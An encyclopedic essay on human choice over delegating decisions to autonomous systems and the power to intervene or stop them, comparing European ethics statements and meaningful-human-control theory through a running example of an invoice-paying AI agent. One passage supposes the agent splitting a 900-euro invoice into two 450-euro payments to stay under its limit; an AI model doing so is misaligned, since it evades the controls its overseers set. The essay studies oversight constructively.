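# Choosing whether, when and how to delegate decisions to autonomous systems, and keeping the power to stop them

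## What the principle claims

Choice over delegation is people's power to decide whether, when and how to hand a decision to a machine, and to take that decision back. The idea is part of the ethics of autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that select and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving cars, stock-trading programs and AI agents, which use an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and act through tools such as software, accounts or the web.

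In Europe, the principle took its wording from the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an expert panel that advises the European Commission. The statement has no legal force. Under the heading of autonomy, the EGE wrote that all such technologies must respect "the human ability to choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions". It added that users need transparency and predictability to be able to intervene in a system, or terminate it, when they think morality requires it. The EGE puts "autonomous" in quotation marks because it reserves autonomy for people.

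The words "whether, when and how" refer to what people decide before a system acts, while intervention and termination are what they can do once it is running. A person can have one of these powers without the other.

### A company that lets an agent pay its invoices

Suppose a wholesaler lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, a job that a clerk has done until now. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by e-mail, compares each with the order and the delivery note, and tells the bank to pay.

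Delegation means giving a system a decision or action and the authority to carry it out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail their users, defines it in nearly the same way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which responsibility and accountability pass along with authority. The EGE would not accept that for machines, since it held that moral responsibility in any sense stays with people. On its view, the wholesaler gives the agent authority to pay and remains answerable for every payment. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for digital identities for agents, builds a similar distinction into software. Ownership ties the agent to a responsible human, while delegation is a permission that expires at a set time unless the owner revokes it earlier.

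"Whether" is the wholesaler's choice between handing payments to the agent and keeping the clerk. "When" is a condition, such as the agent paying only invoices below 500 euros. "How" covers permissions and confirmations. For example, the agent may draw on one account and pay suppliers already on file, but a clerk must confirm any new supplier or change of bank details.

Specialists in access control have names for such limits. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists conditional delegation, which holds only in stated circumstances, and temporal delegation, which starts or ends at a set time. Group delegation needs the approval of several people. Depth-bounded delegation limits how far an agent may pass its authority to other agents. Without such a limit, the wholesaler's agent could hand part of the job to a system that nobody at the company chose.

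Intervention means changing what a system is doing while it runs, as when the clerk holds a payment the agent is processing because the goods have not arrived. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes it as a temporary change after which the system resumes, unlike an emergency stop. Herrmann also thinks intervention should be rare, and that a company whose staff must intervene repeatedly would do better to reconfigure or replace the system. Override is narrower. It means replacing or reversing one output or decision, as when the clerk changes the agent's figure from 450 euros to 45. Unlike intervention, it can sometimes happen days after the system made the decision.

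Termination ends the system's operation altogether, which for the wholesaler means revoking the agent's access. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), revocation should cancel the agent's credentials, stop any pending actions, and leave the customer's underlying account intact. These steps only affect payments the agent has yet to make. To recover money already paid, the company has to ask the supplier or the bank, and either may refuse.

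Stopping a system partway through a task can also cause problems. If the agent halts after instructing the bank but before updating the books, the clerk may pay the same invoice twice. Engineers therefore use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm. The invoice agent would be in a safe state when no payment order is in transit and the books agree with the bank. Researchers at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory faced a version of this problem in the late 1970s, when they worked on a computer-assisted manipulator arm whose operator could take control by pulling on a stick. The stick and the arm could be in different positions at that moment, so the researchers had to design a separate transition for the takeover.

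Two further terms describe what a person needs to use these powers well. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do in given conditions. Monitorability is how well a person or tool can tell, from what is observable, what the system is doing and whether it is going wrong. The EGE treated transparency and predictability as preconditions for stopping a system. Taken literally, that seems too strong, since the clerk can revoke an agent's access without understanding the agent at all. But she would lack a good reason to do so at one moment rather than another. A good reason need not involve a malfunction. If she learns that a supplier uses forced labour, she may think it wrong to pay a correct invoice that the agent has processed exactly as designed.

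### Degrees of delegation

The wholesaler's options go beyond a clerk or an agent. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms, sets out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The original table runs to three pages; the version below follows the condensed wording that later writers generally use, with the invoice agent added.

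| Level | What the computer does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk reads, checks and pays every invoice |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists what the clerk could do: pay, dispute, postpone and so on |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves out the options that the contract forbids |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends payment, and the clerk pays |
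| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It pays once the clerk has clicked "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It lists payments at noon and makes them at five |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends a notice of each payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It pays, and the clerk finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | It reports the payments that it classes as unusual |
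| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It pays and reports nothing |

One agent can work at several levels at once. If the wholesaler adopts the noon list for invoices below 500 euros and requires approval for larger ones, its agent works at level 6 for the small invoices and at level 5 for the large ones. The step from 6 to 7 matters most for the power to intervene. At level 6 the clerk can hold any payment on the list, but at level 7 she learns of a payment only after the money has gone. She can still pause the run to hold back later payments, but she can only try to recover the one already made.

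Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The invoice agent collects invoices and matches them with orders almost entirely by itself, so the first two functions are highly automated. Deciding is at level 5 or 6, depending on the sum. Acting is highly automated, because once a payment is cleared, the agent sends the bank order without anyone typing it.

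The principle's wording covers only the last two of these functions, because the EGE wrote of delegating "decisions and actions". But a clerk who approves payments based on the agent's comparison of invoice and order already depends on the agent, even though she formally keeps the decision. If the agent misread the delivery note, her approval repeats the error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

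Scales of autonomy for AI agents tend to start from the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, defines five roles, from most to least involved: operator, who directs everything, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent, and can set the conditions for this in advance. An observer can read activity logs and stop the agent with an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise intervene. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the same five roles and applies stricter governance at higher levels of autonomy. Other scales use the same labels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which "consultant" is the AI's role rather than the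 user's.

Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale of automation makes human control look like whatever automation has left over. He treats the two as independent dimensions and argues that designers should seek a high degree of both. The invoice agent gives his view some support, because a noon list with a clear "hold" button gives the clerk more control without giving her back any of the typing. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, another human-factors researcher, that models of types and levels of automation may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scales are therefore safer for describing what a company has delegated than for predicting how its clerk will cope.

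### Who oversees the system, and who holds the choice

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by a European Commission expert group, names three arrangements for human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle, so the clerk can change or hold each payment before it leaves. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation, so the clerk helps to write the payment rules and then watches a dashboard. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. At the wholesaler this is the finance director, who sets the 500-euro limit, reviews the monthly totals and can end the experiment.

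Being in command comes closest to "whether, when and how", while being "in the loop" or "on the loop" concerns the running system. A company can combine these roles, but it can also have a director in command and nobody able to hold an individual payment. The phrase "on the loop" is ambiguous here, because in debates about weapons it means that a person can abort an action, which a clerk with only a dashboard cannot do. More human involvement is also not always better. Herrmann notes that the European guidelines themselves accept that intervention in every cycle may be neither possible nor desirable.

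Meaningful human control is the standard for judging any of these arrangements. The term comes from the debate on weapons and means enough control for a person to be morally responsible for what a system does. A clerk who approves 300 payments an hour is formally in the loop, but she probably does not control the payments in this sense. The EGE raised the possibility that people would serve as moral "crumple zones", present only to absorb the liability when something goes wrong.

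So far "the human" has meant the clerk, the director or the company more or less interchangeably, and the principle's wording permits this. European law separates some of the roles. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definitions. The provider is the person or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The software firm that sells the invoice agent is therefore its provider, and the wholesaler is its deployer. A man who lets the same agent pay his household bills is not a deployer, though he is a user in the everyday sense.

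As the Act stood before its amendment in July 2026, that article defined neither "user" nor "affected person". The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, had defined "affected person". In ordinary terms, this is someone a system makes a decision about. For the invoice agent, it might be a self-employed haulier waiting to be paid.

The principle means something different for each of them. The deployer decides whether, when and how to delegate. The provider determines which options the deployer has, because a company can set a limit or hold a payment only if the software allows it. The clerk may have had no say in whether the agent was brought in, but she can intervene if her employer gives her that power. The haulier can neither delegate nor intervene, and a rule that protects the wholesaler's freedom to choose helps her only if she can also reach a person who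 will look at her invoice.

### What evidence can test

Part of the principle is a claim about what people are owed, which no experiment could refute. Someone might hold that the wholesaler should have the choice even if it chooses badly. But the principle is also meant to keep people in control of what systems do, and whether it does so depends on facts about people and machines.

People would have to delegate sensibly, handing over the tasks that a system does better or where mistakes do little harm, keeping the rest, and changing their minds as they learn more. Herrmann, drawing on work by Okamura and Yamada, describes two ways to fail. Over-trust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, which leads to harmful errors. Under-trust means trusting it less than its reliability warrants, which leads to needless checking. Researchers can look for both by offering people a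 system of known accuracy and recording when they use it.

They would also have to be able to foresee what the system will do and follow what it is doing. Permissions alone do not ensure this. *Babysitting AI Agents* focuses more on whether agents use their authority as users expect than on how much authority users give them. The invoice agent could stay within every limit and still surprise the company, for example by settling a 900-euro invoice in two payments of 450, or by paying every supplier a month early and emptying the account. Observation is needed to find out how often agents do such things and whether anyone notices.

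Finally, a stop would have to work in time. Someone must notice the problem and decide to act, the command must reach the system, and the system must come to a safe state before it does irreversible harm. For the wholesaler, much depends on whether the clerk presses "hold" before five o'clock. Feng and colleagues list what happens after the emergency off switch is used as an open question for designers of the most autonomous agents.

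## How European ethics statements word the principle

In the year or so before the EGE published its sentence about delegation in March 2018, AI researchers meeting in California, the European Parliament and an advisory committee of the European Union each published something similar. European bodies have reworded the idea several times since. None of these texts is law. They are good evidence of what each group could agree on, and the differences between them show what each group found important or difficult. They don't show that the principle works, because a committee can't find out by drafting a statement whether a clerk will notice a bad payment or whether a stop button will halt it in time.

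### Forerunners from 2017

The closest match to the principle came from outside Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) list 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar, California, and more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have signed them. The sixteenth, "Human Control", is that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. The EGE described the list as one of the leading initiatives in the field.

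The EGE's version adds "when", which covers timing and conditions, and it applies to actions as well as decisions. A larger difference is that the Asilomar principle doesn't mention stopping or understanding a system. Two other Asilomar principles deal with transparency, but only where a system has caused harm or taken part in a judicial decision. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) called these two much too narrow because many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. The EGE later asked for transparency in all autonomous systems and included it in the same principle as the choice to delegate.

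It is also hard to tell what would break the Asilomar principle. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, put this question to several researchers. The psychologist Joshua Greene replied that because people create AI, somebody has in some sense delegated every decision it makes. He suggested a narrower reading, that people want to have decided which decisions machines should make. The person directing a walking robot, for example, has accepted that the robot will choose where each foot lands, as long as its steps do not conflict with a higher-level command. On this reading, the wholesaler complies if it has deliberately left its agent to match invoices with orders, but not if the agent has started to split large invoices into small payments and nobody considered whether it should.

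Greene thought that even this reading would be difficult to apply to flexible systems. An employer who tells someone to solve a problem does not add that they must not break the law or spend all the company's money on it. Those limits are loose, unspoken and very important. Greene therefore asked how anyone can delegate something to an open-ended machine without delegating everything. The EGE's wording leaves this question open because it does not indicate how specific an act of delegation must be.

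Two weeks after Hibbard's criticism, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution asking the Commission to propose a directive, since the Parliament cannot table EU legislation itself. A summary in the Parliament's register of procedures, also titled *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Members considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". For surgical robots, they asked for "supervised autonomy", under which a human surgeon always plans the treatment and makes the final decision to carry it out. This goes beyond protecting a choice over delegation, because a surgeon who preferred to leave the final decision to the robot could not do so.

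The practical detail is in an annex, the Charter on Robotics, which contains a voluntary code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. The engineers' code describes autonomy as the capacity to make an informed, uncoerced decision about the terms of interaction with robots. It also treats reversibility as a necessary condition of control. Engineers would give a robot a model of which actions it can reverse and how, so that a user can undo the last action or a series of actions and return to a point where the work was still good. The EGE's statement has no such rule. The Charter's rule would separate the invoice agent's draft payments, which the clerk can delete, from its completed transfers, which she cannot undo.

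Under the licence for designers, a robot should have "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", provided they are consistent with reasonable design objectives. A designer could therefore argue, sometimes correctly, that a switch would defeat the purpose of the machine. The same resolution warns that a patient may die if somebody hacks or switches off a device implanted in their body. The licence also asks designers to ensure that robots behave predictably, and to analyse how predictable the person and the robot are together, allowing for misinterpretation and for failures by either. In the main text, members paired predictability with "directability" and said that the two determine what information people and robots need to share.

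The Parliament asked designers to build in a kill switch, but its licence for users does not give them a right to use it. Users may expect a robot to perform the tasks for which it was explicitly designed. They should be aware of its limitations and consider other people's privacy, which includes turning off video monitors during intimate procedures. The Parliament's definition of a smart robot also requires at least a minor physical support, which would exclude the invoice agent, but the EGE expressly included software such as trading bots.

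The third forerunner, an opinion on AI from the European Economic and Social Committee, introduced the phrase "human in command" to these debates. The committee advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil-society groups. According to the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union (2017), the German edition of the EU's Official Journal, it adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The committee recommended an approach in which machines remain machines and people retain control over them at all times, and repeated this wording in a position paper (European Economic and Social Committee, 2019). It also rejected legal personality for robots, which the Parliament had asked the Commission to examine, arguing that it would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and make it easier for developers and users to act carelessly.

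Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, came closest to the EGE's later wording. In the European Economic and Social Committee's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, she argued that people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". She said she meant more than technical control, and that it was "up to us" whether machines perform certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions. The EGE does not mention the Committee's opinion, so it may have borrowed the wording or arrived at it independently.

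Muller's "us" mostly refers to a society deciding what kind of automation it wants, and only secondarily to a person deciding whether to switch something on. A patient whose hospital has already bought a diagnostic system may have taken part in the first decision as a voter but have no part in the second. Muller also thought the choice should depend on risk. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports her view that people should make high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's assistance. A machine could make other decisions, but only if a person could explain its reasons. Two years later, the European Economic and Social Committee (2019) added in another opinion that workers must receive training in how to stop machines in an emergency. This is unusually practical for this kind of text, since most of the others are written as if anyone with a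 stop button will know when and how to press it.

### The EGE's reasoning

Fifteen members of the EGE adopted the statement on 9 March 2018, with Christiane Woopen as chair and Jeroen van den Hoven as rapporteur. The group had advised the Commission on the ethics of science and technology since 1991, according to TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The views are the members' own, and a notice at the front of the document cautions against taking them as the Commission's official position. The statement proposes nine principles, drawn from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, as a first step towards guidelines that could later support standards and legislation. The second principle, autonomy, covers the choice of whether, when and how to delegate decisions.

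Before setting out the principles, the members explained why machines do not have autonomy. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the capacity of persons to think up norms for themselves, choose among them and live by them. This capacity typically involves self-awareness and acting on one's own reasons and values. In the members' view only human beings have it, so "autonomous" is "somewhat of a misnomer" for an artefact, however advanced. The Parliament had applied the word to robots, defining autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control, but added that such autonomy is purely technological.

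The EGE concludes that a machine cannot have the moral standing of a person and that people cannot shift responsibility onto it, whether responsibility means causing an outcome, accounting for it, paying for the damage or taking the blame. Much of this rests on definition, and the members mostly assert, rather than argue, that no future machine could meet their conditions. The case for keeping a choice over delegation does not depend on whether a machine could be autonomous. The wholesaler may also want to decide whether, when and how to hand its payments to an outside accountant, and to be able to dismiss her later, although nobody doubts that she is autonomous.

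The principle itself takes up four sentences. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Autonomy implies freedom. People must be able to set their own standards and norms and live according to them.
2. Freedom translates into human responsibility.
3. Responsibility requires control over autonomous systems and knowledge about them.
4. These systems must therefore honour people's choice over delegation.
5. That choice also involves transparency and predictability.
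6. Without transparency and predictability, users could not intervene in a system or terminate it if they considered this morally required.

The link between responsibility and control is the most persuasive. It seems unfair to blame a person for something she could neither foresee nor prevent, and the EGE's worry about people serving as "crumple zones" makes sense only on that assumption. The link between control and choice is weaker, because a person can have either without the other. The words "this also involves", which join choice to transparency, do not make clear whether transparency is part of the choice, a condition for it, or just desirable alongside it.

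The EGE's first principle, human dignity, gives some further support. The EGE holds that dignity lies partly in people's relations with one another, so people should know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human being, and should keep the right "to vest certain tasks to the human or the machine". A patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a doctor could appeal to this right even if she would bear no responsibility for what a machine told her. The EGE also sets a stricter standard for systems that manage people than for the automation of production. It says that meaningful human intervention must be possible in matters that concern human beings, and that it would be unethical to manage people as one manages objects. By that standard, an agent that ranks hauliers by reliability and gives the lower-ranked ones less work needs closer attention than one that reorders packing tape.

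### What the EGE left open

The principle of autonomy gives the choice to humans in general, but it gives the power to intervene or terminate to "users", which leaves out the haulier. Under dignity, the EGE wanted limits on how algorithms classify people, particularly people who do not know about it, and under the rule of law it included a right to redress. These protections could help the haulier complain about what the agent did to her, but they do not let her interrupt it.

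"Humans" may also mean citizens acting together. The EGE wanted democratic debate to settle the key decisions about how to regulate AI, and it described democracy as a means of self-determination. But a collective choice can remove an individual one. If a parliament decides that an algorithm will assess every tax return, a taxpayer who would prefer a human assessor cannot have one. The statement contains no rule for resolving such conflicts.

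The EGE's wording applies only when users consider a stop "morally required". Read literally, this excludes someone who wants to end a system because it is expensive or irritating, or because she has changed her mind, though the EGE probably did not intend to exclude her. It also makes the user's own judgment decisive. If the clerk thinks she has a duty to hold a payment and the finance director thinks she has a duty to release it, both are users, and the EGE gave no procedure for deciding who prevails. The EGE also did not consider that a stop might itself do harm.

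Finally, the members did not specify how much predictability is enough. This omission matters because the same document describes the leading systems of the day as opaque. The members wrote that the actions of these systems are often no longer intelligible, that no one can understand exactly how AlphaGo beat the human Go champion, and that many systems may do things their designers and owners did not foresee. The more plausible reading of the principle is that users need to foresee the limits of a system's behaviour. If they had to foresee each output, these systems would fail the EGE's own principle, yet the members did not ask anyone to withdraw them. The wholesaler, for example, can know that its agent will never pay more than 500 euros without asking, even though it cannot tell how the agent will read a smudged delivery note. The Parliament's licence for designers is somewhat closer to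 a usable requirement because it identifies the kinds of uncertainty to examine, but it gives no threshold either.

### Deciding to delegate, and deciding again

In November 2018, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and other scholars in the AI4People group published the first European text to develop the idea into a model. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* compared six existing sets of principles, including the EGE's and the Asilomar list, and reduced them to five headings. Under autonomy, it proposed a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may delegate a decision when there is a strong enough reason, such as efficacy, to accept the loss of control. They should be able, in principle, to override any delegation and take the decision back.

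Their example is an aircraft pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the plane. It illustrates the model well, but it is a favourable case because the pilot has years of training, has the instruments in front of her, and knows how to fly the plane without the autopilot. A company that dismissed its clerk two years ago can revoke its invoice agent's access just as easily, but may then have nobody who knows how to check an invoice. "In principle" could cover both situations, because it requires only that an override be possible, whatever it would cost and however long it would take anyone to carry on the work by other means.

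AI4People explained more clearly than the EGE when delegation is justified, since the EGE protected the choice without explaining how to make it well. On the decide-to-delegate model, a person has to weigh what a machine does better against the control she gives up, and for minor decisions delegating will often be the better choice. Floridi and his co-authors also noted, briefly, that people make these choices in particular circumstances and that the power to make them is unequally distributed in society. Few of the other texts mention this. The wholesaler can negotiate with its software supplier, but the haulier has to accept the payment system as it is. AI4People also recommended that governments use public participation to find out which tasks and decisions should not be delegated to AI at all.

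### From principle to checklist

The Commission had meanwhile decided to produce its own guidelines. In a March 2018 announcement carried by Wired-Gov, it promised that they would follow a wide consultation and build on the EGE's statement. It gave the drafting to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose members included Muller and Floridi. The texts are therefore connected, since AI4People drew on the EGE and the expert group drew on both. They do agree on choice over delegation, but their agreement counts for less than if separate groups had each arrived at it independently.

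The expert group published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Respect for human autonomy is the first of its four ethical principles. The choice to delegate reappears under human oversight, as part of having a "human in command". Whoever is in command can also set the degree of human discretion during a system's use, or make sure that someone can override its decisions. Muller had applied the phrase mainly to society's choices, whereas the expert group made it a form of oversight that an organisation can adopt. This makes the idea more practical but weaker, because the guidelines present human-in-command as one of three possible arrangements, while the EGE had required every autonomous technology to honour the choice.

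The group accepted that people often cannot or should not intervene in every decision cycle, so it added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. If the wholesaler wanted its agent to pay invoices the moment they arrived, with no noon list for the clerk to check, it could compensate by first running the agent for several months on old invoices. The EGE's wording does not allow for substituting testing for oversight in this way. The substitution is sensible where a system handles thousands of cases an hour, but it only works for problems that somebody thought to test. It doesn't help a user who learns something new about a supplier and wants to hold a payment on moral grounds.

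The guidelines came with a trial list of questions for developers and deployers. One asked whether they had a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely where needed, and whether using it would end the process entirely, end part of it, or hand control to a person. The final version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* of July 2020, kept the question about the stop button but dropped the follow-up about what using it would do. The word "safely" goes further than the EGE's "terminate", because it calls for a safe state as well as a stop. The follow-up would have been useful, because without it a wholesaler can truthfully answer yes if its agent has a button that halts new payments, even if the button leaves forty bank orders half finished. The list is a voluntary self-assessment, so nobody outside the organisation need see the answer.

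Elsewhere the 2020 list does more for people in the haulier's position. It distinguishes the end-user from the "subject", a person or group whom the system affects, and includes a question about whether organisations can detect and respond to harmful effects on either. The haulier still depends on the wholesaler for protection, but at least someone has to consider how the system affects her.

### Later restatements

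The European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, signed by the presidents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission in December 2022, does not use the earlier language of delegation. The signatories undertook to ensure that nobody uses AI to pre-empt people's choices, for instance about health, education, employment or private life. They also promised transparency about the use of algorithms and human supervision of all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. The declaration applies to "everyone", so it covers people affected by a system as well as those who use it, but it does not mention stopping a system. "Pre-empt" also describes a different danger from the one that concerned the EGE, because a system can narrow the options of a person who has never delegated anything, for example by filtering out job advertisements that she would have answered.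 The three institutions gave the text political weight, but they described it as declaratory, and signing it changed no legal rule.

The German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament, took up delegation again in its March 2023 opinion *Humans and Machines*. Like the EGE, it held that machines cannot act in the full sense or bear moral responsibility, but it mainly asked whether handing a task to a machine expands or diminishes people's authorship of their own actions. The answer can differ from one person to the next. A program that drafts decisions on benefits may give an administrator more time for difficult cases while making it harder for applicants to get anyone to consider their circumstances. The EGE's wording doesn't allow for this difference, because it treats "the human ability to choose" as a single thing that a technology either honours or does not.

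The council also worried that delegation can gradually make it harder to take a task back. People lose skills they no longer practise, organisations come to depend on their systems, and someone with formal authority to decide may simply follow the machine's suggestion. The council therefore assessed delegation separately in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and it opposed the complete replacement of doctors. Its assessment is more useful to a hospital or a benefits office than the EGE's single sentence, though harder to quote.

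*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) announced the EGE's statement of 8 September 2026 on combining AI with data from the brain and nervous system. In it, the group shifts its focus from individual devices and the privacy of such data to what it calls an infrastructure approach. In 2018, by contrast, the EGE started from a user and a system that she could terminate. A patient who can take off a headset cannot by herself switch off an infrastructure in which many organisations reuse her data.

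### The texts compared

| Text | Who chooses | What people can stop | What knowledge the text requires | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | "Humans" | Not mentioned in the control principle | Causes of harm and reasons for judicial decisions, under separate principles | Voluntary signature |
| European Parliament, 2017 | The surgeon, for surgery; otherwise unspecified | The robot, by kill switch; single actions, by undoing them | Predictable behaviour and traceable decisions | Request to the Commission, with a voluntary code |
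| European Economic and Social Committee, 2017 | Mainly society as a whole | People keep control "at all times" | A person who can explain the machine's reasons, according to Muller | Advisory opinion |
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, 2018 | "Humans" | The whole system, if users consider it morally required | Transparency and predictability, with no measure of either | Advisory statement |
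| AI4People, 2018 | "Humans", with unequal power to choose | Any delegation, in principle | Intelligible systems and clear accountability, under a separate principle | Scholars' proposal |
| High-Level Expert Group, 2019 and 2020 | Whoever is in command of the system | An operation, safely, when needed | Enough for users to understand and challenge the system, where possible | Voluntary guidance |
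| European Declaration, 2022 | "Everyone" | Not mentioned | When and where algorithms and AI are in use | Political commitment |
| German Ethics Council, 2023 | Depends on the field and the people concerned | No general power | Enough to check a result before relying on it | Advisory opinion |

None of the eight texts gives an affected person the power to stop a system, so the haulier can at best hope that someone at the wholesaler is supervising the outcome. The texts also contain no figures, so a company that wanted to comply with any of them would have to decide for itself how often its agent may surprise the clerk, and how many seconds the agent may take to stop after she presses "hold".

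## Arguments for keeping the choice and the power to stop, and objections to them

The EGE gave only a few sentences of argument for letting people choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions, and most of the other European texts give even less. There are three arguments for the principle, based on self-determination, responsibility and the correction of errors. They have different premises and support slightly different conclusions, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

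### Self-determination

People are entitled to run their lives by their own standards. A machine decides by standards that somebody set, and a person who can neither refuse the machine nor take the decision back has to live by someone else's standards. She should therefore keep the choice. *Autonomy and Automation* (Fossa, 2022) applies this argument to self-driving cars, where designers, engineers, manufacturers and policy-makers may end up making personal decisions for passengers without the right or any particular competence to do so. For example, a passenger may want to avoid certain roads to protect her privacy, while her car takes the fastest route.

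The argument holds even when people choose badly, since a passenger who picks a slow route has still chosen it herself. But it only covers people's own affairs. A company has no life to run by its own standards, so the argument gives the wholesaler little reason to insist on a choice about its invoice agent.

It is also unclear how much a person must decide herself. Fossa finds two meanings of autonomy in a 2020 report on driverless mobility by a European Commission expert group: deciding how the vehicle moves, and being free to pursue a good life, which travel helps people do. The first meaning favours cars that share control with a driver, while the second favours full automation, because a blind passenger gains independence only if the car never needs her to take the wheel. Fossa leaves this conflict unresolved, but it is less serious for the choice to delegate than for the power to intervene,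 since a passenger can decide whether to get in and where to go without ever touching the brake.

### Responsibility and meaningful human control

The argument from responsibility has three premises. The first is that somebody must answer for what a system does. The second is that a machine cannot, as Robbins (2020) maintains in *Meaningful Human Control over Opaque Machines*. The third is that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for something she had no control over. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn of this unfairness and also of the danger that nobody is responsible at all. If all three premises are true, some person needs real control over the system.

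Meaningful human control is the usual name for control of this kind. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it entered United Nations talks on autonomous weapons the following year. Critics of these weapons mainly objected that robots could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, that it was wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime. Many governments and scholars endorsed the term before anyone had worked out what it required, and Liu and Xu report that it still has no generally accepted definition.

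Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to provide one. Their paper appeared nine days before the EGE adopted its statement, for which van den Hoven was rapporteur. They started from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to processes that include machines and derived two necessary conditions.

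The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. A good record is therefore not enough to meet this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. An invoice agent would fail in the same way if it accepted genuine invoices only because the wholesaler's honest suppliers happened to use the same accounting program.

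The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects. Nobody meets the condition if, for example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The understanding can come before the event, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot should check before flying whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that its designers should make this check possible.

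This account only partly supports keeping the power to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think a person must always approve each attack shortly before it happens, and the reasons a system tracks may belong to a designer or a legislator instead of its user. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even if its owner interprets them differently. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack has control in this sense, which is why he is guilty.

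A company may also put a person in charge in name only, which was the EGE's worry about moral "crumple zones". Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral one protects the technology at the operator's expense.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut itself down correctly after a fault in the feedwater system, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Valves that workers had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed their position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, which had started automatically.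 More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she also points to the control room's poor design and to managers who had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. The operators had a working override and used it, which made them easier to blame. The argument from responsibility therefore supports giving a person an override only if she also has the information and time to use it well, because otherwise she may be worse off than with no override.

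### Correcting errors: the off-switch game

The third argument is practical. Nobody can write down everything people want from a system, so it will sometimes do the wrong thing. If a person can notice this and stop the system, the mistake does less harm.

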